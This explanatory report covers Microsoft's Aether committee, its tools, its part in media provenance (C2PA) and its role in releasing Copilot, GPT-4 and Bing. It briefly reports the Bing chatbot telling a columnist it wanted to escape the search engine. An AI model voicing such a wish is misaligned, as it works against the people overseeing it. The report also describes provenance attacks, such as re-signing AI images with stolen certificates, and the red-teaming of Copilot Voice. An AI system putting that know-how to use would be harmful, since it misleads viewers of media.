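The evidence that readable models help people make better decisions is mixed. In one experiment in Microsoft's review, participants who used a supposedly interpretable model to predict New York apartment prices had trouble noticing when it was clearly wrong, apparently because its details overloaded them. Experts can make similar mistakes. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur et al., 2020) found that data scientists often over-trusted interpretability tools.

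A large study of hiring decisions found that people made significantly fewer gender-biased decisions when their recommendations came from an opaque neural network than when they came from a simpler model that seemed easier to understand. The researchers think people relied more on their own judgement when they could not work out how the system reached its answer. Aether participants helped write both this study and the apartment study, which provide some evidence against trusting readable models too much.

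The Responsible AI Toolbox provides dashboards that developers can use to find where a model's errors are concentrated, investigate their causes and study cause and effect in the data. An overall accuracy figure can hide a serious problem. A model that makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases is 95% accurate, but 40 of those errors could affect the same group of 80 people.

The Aether Data Documentation Template, one of the few tools that carry the committee's name, prompts a dataset's creators to write down their assumptions and the risks of using the data. Researchers created it by revising an earlier proposal, Datasheets for Datasets, after finding that AI practitioners documented their datasets informally and inconsistently.

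Microsoft developed its newer open-source tools largely in response to AI agents. Its 2026 transparency report describes ASSERT, a framework that turns a company's written policies for an agent into tests developers can run repeatedly.

### Security and reliability

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar et al., 2019) lists intentional and unintentional failures. Attackers cause intentional failures, for example by adding misleading examples to the training data. Unintentional failures can occur when conditions in the real world differ from those in the training data. Reliability researchers at Microsoft have also studied failures that developers introduce when they improve a system. In Microsoft's example, an update to a model that detects cancerous moles could make it more accurate overall but much worse on facial moles, and a doctor who had learned to trust the old version might not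 notice. Developers can train the new version to avoid errors that the old one did not make, but this lowers its accuracy somewhat, and the doctor would still need to know that the system had changed. In experiments, researchers adjusted the training to individual users and improved the tradeoff by up to 300% for some users.

### Media provenance

Aether's strongest claim to a lasting technical result is in content provenance, meaning verifiable records of where a piece of media came from and how it was changed. Eric Horvitz writes that the Aether Media Provenance project began in 2019 as one of the committee's strategic projects, to find ways to certify that media was authentic. That year it led to Project Origin, a collaboration between Microsoft, the BBC, CBC and the *New York Times*. Microsoft later co-founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes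 the open standard behind "Content Credentials". Horvitz puts its membership at over 100 companies.

Microsoft's main technical report on the subject, *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), instead credits the original idea and prototype to a Microsoft Research team led by Horvitz. Horvitz is an author of that report, as are two of the three colleagues who went with him to the BBC in 2019. Both accounts could be accurate, since the same people worked for Microsoft Research and took part in Aether.

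The C2PA standard binds a signed record to a file in four steps:

1. A camera or program computes a hash of the file, a short code derived from its contents. If anyone changes the contents, the hash changes too.
2. It puts the hash in a record called a manifest, together with statements about the file, such as which device or AI tool made it, when, and what edits followed.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret cryptographic key and attaches it to the file. A certificate links the key to the signer.
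4. Anyone who receives the file can use software to check the signature, confirm that the signer is on a trusted list, and compute the hash again to see whether it matches.

If someone alters the picture, the hash no longer matches. If they also replace the hash in the manifest, the signature fails, because they don't have the signer's key.

A valid record proves who signed the statements and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the statements are true or that a photograph wasn't staged. Records are also easy to lose, so a missing record isn't evidence that a picture is fake. A screenshot doesn't include the manifest, and some social media sites remove it when a user uploads a file.

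Young and colleagues recommend adding an invisible watermark that points to a copy of the manifest on a server, so that software can find the copy if the attached manifest is missing. They worked through 60 possible combinations of results from checking the manifest, the watermark and a fingerprint, which is a looser kind of hash that survives small edits. Only 20 gave high confidence, and in all of them the file exactly matched either its attached manifest or the one the watermark led to. If a site compresses a picture as well as removing its manifest, confidence will be low even with the watermark, because the manifest's hash will no longer match.

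An attacker can also use accurate records to mislead people. Someone who wants to discredit a real photograph can make a trivial edit with an AI tool, which correctly records that AI modified the picture. If a website reduces this record to an "AI" label, viewers may think the whole photograph is fake. Young and colleagues recommend showing which part of the picture changed and, where possible, a small image of the original.

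In the reverse attack, the attacker makes an AI picture look real by removing its record and signing it again as a photograph with a stolen certificate. Computers and cameras that sign files offline are especially vulnerable, because an owner with full control of a computer can interfere with the signing software. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard lets certificates show how secure the signing device was, and a certification programme launched in 2025 checks products against the standard. Of the projects described here, C2PA has the clearest record of active development in 2026.

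Signing can endanger people who need to stay anonymous, such as someone filming abuses by their government. Microsoft has released an open-source prototype of techniques that protect a signer's identity while keeping the record verifiable.

Some lawmakers expect more from these methods than they can deliver. California's AI Transparency Act requires AI companies to add disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as this is technically feasible. Young and colleagues consider permanence unachievable, because a skilled attacker can remove even the best watermarks. Another part of the law may do more good, because it would reduce one of the most common causes of lost provenance data. As they describe it, large platforms must keep this data in uploaded files where feasible from January 2027.

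When the report came out in February 2026, The Decoder wrote that it was unclear whether Microsoft would follow its own recommendations. By September the company had adopted at least the central one in principle. Its transparency report describes pairing watermarks with C2PA records and preparing to do so across "relevant product surfaces", a phrase that could cover few or many products.

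## Aether and the release of generative AI

By the time Microsoft began shipping products built on OpenAI's models, the Office of Responsible AI had taken over Aether's reviews of sensitive uses. Aether could still influence a release, but only by persuading the executives and engineers responsible for it. Reporters have written a good deal about how Microsoft released these products, but mostly about two other bodies, which are easy to confuse with Aether:

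- Ethics and Society was a team inside Microsoft's AI organisation that worked with product designers. Microsoft closed it in March 2023.
- The Deployment Safety Board was a joint body through which Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to review powerful models before release.

### The Laser studies of Copilot and GPT-4

The main evidence that Aether had a part in these releases comes from Eric Horvitz. He cites two of the committee's Laser studies, which are long projects on disruptive technologies. One was on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type, and the other was on GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind Bing's chatbot. Horvitz calls the studies influential and writes that they gave the product teams guidance months before general availability.

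Horvitz says Laser studies examine what a system can do, identify behaviour that could cause harm, and recommend safeguards, further research and continuing review. He does not say what either study found or how the teams responded. Microsoft has not published the reports, and no source shows that either study changed or delayed a release. As the committee's chair, Horvitz knows whether the studies took place, but he is not a neutral judge of their influence.

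Guidance issued months before a product's general release could still have come after people began using it. GitHub opened Copilot to a limited group of programmers in June 2021, a year before its general release. Bing was using an early version of GPT-4 to answer questions in February 2023, about five weeks before OpenAI released the model under that name. GPT-4 belonged to OpenAI, so Aether could advise Microsoft on how to use it but had no authority over how OpenAI trained it.

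Some of Microsoft's later safeguards address problems that a study of Copilot would probably have raised. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the company tested whether its systems reproduced code from public, licensed GitHub repositories, and in September 2024 it began offering customers a tool that flags such matches. It also gave customers a way to measure security vulnerabilities in AI-generated code. Aether may have recommended such work years earlier, but Microsoft does not credit the committee.

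Microsoft has disclosed much more about some later reviews. Before the company released Copilot Voice, a spoken version of its assistant, in October 2024, reviewers from the Office of Responsible AI had internal and external testers attack the system. One risk was that it would imitate a real person's voice, so the product team added a check that blocks any output that differs too much from the available voices. Microsoft also tested a version of Phi-4, a family of small models, that accepts speech. The model inferred sensitive attributes, such as a speaker's personality or country of origin, in 27% of test prompts. An instruction not to do so cut the rate to 0.4%. Comparable figures for Copilot or GPT-4 would let outsiders judge whether Aether found the important problems and whether the product teams fixed them.

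### Bing and the joint safety board

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited set of users in February 2023. Within days the *New York Times* had put one conversation on its front page. The chatbot had told the columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him. *Fortune* (2023) reported that Microsoft and OpenAI hurried to reassure the public.

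OpenAI had warned Microsoft about launching a Bing chatbot that ran on an unreleased version of GPT-4 and gave inconsistent answers, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Microsoft had a strong commercial reason to go ahead. It had told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*.

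Aether may have identified the same problems when it studied GPT-4, in which case Microsoft either overrode the advice or adopted safeguards that failed. It may also have missed how the model would behave in long conversations. Horvitz's account is compatible with all of these explanations, so Bing's troubles are not evidence that Microsoft ignored the committee.

Microsoft had a more formal check on new models, the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft says that it and OpenAI established the board's processes in 2021, well before any law required them. A model that crossed certain thresholds needed a review before its first release or its use in other products. For each review, the companies' teams documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, drawing on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and OpenAI's experience with advanced systems. Microsoft says GPT-4 went through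 this process.

According to two journalistic accounts, however, Microsoft had already tested GPT-4 on the public in India without the board's approval. One is by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*, whose book on OpenAI is the subject of *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. The other is a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), they found that Microsoft ran the test through Bing in 2022, against OpenAI's advice and without telling users.

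Microsoft's account of the Indian tests changed. After Roose's conversation, reporters noticed that users in India had apparently complained about the chatbot in November 2022. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, "based on earlier models". In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that some staff believed Microsoft had put an updated GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly. Microsoft denied this, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, and its spokesman Frank Shaw told the *Times* that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4. Microsoft later confirmed that they had. According to Madhyamam, it did so after the *New Yorker* article of April 2026.

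That confirmation settles which model Microsoft used, but the claim that approval was missing still rests on the journalists' sources. Some of those sources were probably close to OpenAI's board, since both accounts focus on what its directors did not know. One director, Tasha McCauley, learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not mentioned it. In Hagey's account, Altman also told the board that the joint safety body had approved three changes to GPT-4, but another director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one.

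No source describes Aether as taking part in the decision to test in India, so the episode does not show Microsoft rejecting its advice. But it suggests that an advisory committee could do little to stop a determined product team. If a team could go ahead without a board that both companies had set up to review releases, Aether could influence the team only if it was willing to ask for advice and listen.

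### The closure of Ethics and Society

Ethics and Society had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers at its peak in 2020. Platformer reports that they helped product teams apply the Office of Responsible AI's principles and wrote rules where there were none. They also created Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagined how a product could do harm. Ethics and Society worked on the design of products, whereas Aether advised from outside the product groups.

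In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained why at a staff meeting, and Platformer obtained a recording. He said that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella were pressing very hard to take OpenAI's latest models and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed". An employee asked him to reconsider, but he refused. He said the team was not going away but "evolving", with more of its work moving into the product teams. On 6 March 2023 the remaining members learned that Microsoft was eliminating the team as part of 10,000 job cuts across the company.

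Nadella led the executives who received Aether's advice on hard cases, and Scott was one of its sponsors, so both could have slowed a release if an Aether study recommended it. In the recording, Montgomery was describing their wishes second-hand, and they may have thought that early guidance would let the company move quickly without undue risk. Even so, his explanation to his own staff is better evidence of the company's priorities that autumn than its public statements.

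The team had also written a memo about Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E system to make pictures from written descriptions. Team members found that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium could produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own work. They worried about harm to artists and to Microsoft's brand. They suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would show an artist's work for sale when someone searched for their name.

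Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither suggestion before releasing the tool in a handful of countries in October 2022. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both statements could be true if the company made other changes. Because the memo reached a reporter, outsiders can compare its advice with what happened, which they can't do for either of Aether's Laser studies.

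Microsoft replied more broadly that it was investing more in responsible AI. Platformer counted three groups still working on the subject after the layoffs, presumably including Aether. In May 2023 Brad Smith wrote in Microsoft's *Governing AI* that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI at the company. Gizmodo reported that there were more than 400 by the end of the year. These numbers suggest that Microsoft was not abandoning the work, but headcount is a poor measure of power over a release. The total may also include former members of Ethics and Society, most of whom had moved to other jobs at Microsoft.

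### Aether in Microsoft's own reports

Aether was already becoming less prominent in Microsoft's account of its history. In *Governing AI*, Smith wrote that the company founded its programme of sensitive-use reviews in 2019, the year the Office of Responsible AI began. But in 2018 he had said that Aether's advice contributed to Microsoft's decision to turn down some face recognition deals.

Microsoft has published a report on its responsible AI work every year since 2024. *Providing further transparency on our responsible AI efforts* presented the first as an account of Microsoft's practices after a year of bringing generative AI products to customers. The 2025 report lists Aether as part of Microsoft's "Responsible AI community", along with Microsoft Research, its responsible AI engineers and its AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses. A footnote explains that the committee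 and its working groups provide expertise on current technology and emerging trends. By comparison, the report describes several of the Office of Responsible AI's reviews in detail and counts 67 operations by the red team in 2024.

In the 2026 report, Microsoft describes who governs its AI work without mentioning Aether. The Responsible AI Council holds quarterly oversight meetings. Its members are corporate vice presidents from across the company, including engineering and sales. Leaders in each division put new policies into practice, with help from champions in the product groups. Microsoft's responsible AI leaders also report to the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee of the board of directors.

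The 2026 description omits Aether partly because it covers only people with formal duties. In 2025 Microsoft distinguished these people, whom it called the "Governance Community", from the wider community to which Aether belonged. But Microsoft still credits the red team and Microsoft Research with specific work in 2026, so Aether's lower profile probably also reflects a smaller role.

The Office of Responsible AI had already taken on work very similar to Aether's remaining task before it launched its Emerging Technologies programme in 2025. In 2024 its Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team drafted guidance on audio systems, image editing and agents for product teams to use until the company had a formal policy. The team included engineers, lawyers and social scientists and could call on a panel of specialists from elsewhere in the company, which gave the office much of the mixed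 expertise that had once made Aether unusual.

Other parts of the company also study new capabilities. In February 2025 Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework for tracking capabilities that someone could use to threaten national security or public safety. In 2026 it updated the framework to address the risk of losing control of an AI system. The red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025.

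The volume of releases also limits what a committee can contribute. Product teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases for expert guidance in 2024, and nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026. Aether could spend weeks or months studying at most a handful of them. Its advice would be most useful on the rare new model that changes what many products can do, as GPT-4 did.

On his page, Eric Horvitz writes in the present tense that Aether advises senior leaders and organises Laser studies. The page is undated, and Microsoft has not said whether the committee is still active. Aether most likely still provides expert advice, while the office decides which cases need it.

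### How Aether's powers compare

Other AI companies have given their advisers different powers and degrees of independence. In March 2019 Google appointed eight outsiders to an advisory council on AI ethics. Google publicly named the members and planned to publish a summary of their discussions, but it gave them no power to block a product. Employees protested against one of the appointments, and Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it. Aether's members are less independent because they work for Microsoft, but this also meant they could study a confidential model months before its release, which few companies would allow an outside council to do.

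IBM's AI ethics board is closer to Aether in its membership, since IBM chooses the members from its own staff. But the board has a role in decisions about products as well as policies, so it can in principle stop a project. IBM has published general papers under the board's name, which contain little about how often it has refused a project. Microsoft has likewise published research by Aether's members while keeping the committee's advice private.

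Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has gone furthest in giving power to people outside its management. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and the trustees, whose names Anthropic publishes, choose their own successors. The trust does not vote on individual models, but the directors it elects can replace a chief executive who releases one recklessly. Aether has no such power over Microsoft's executives, who can reject its advice without publicly disclosing that they received it.
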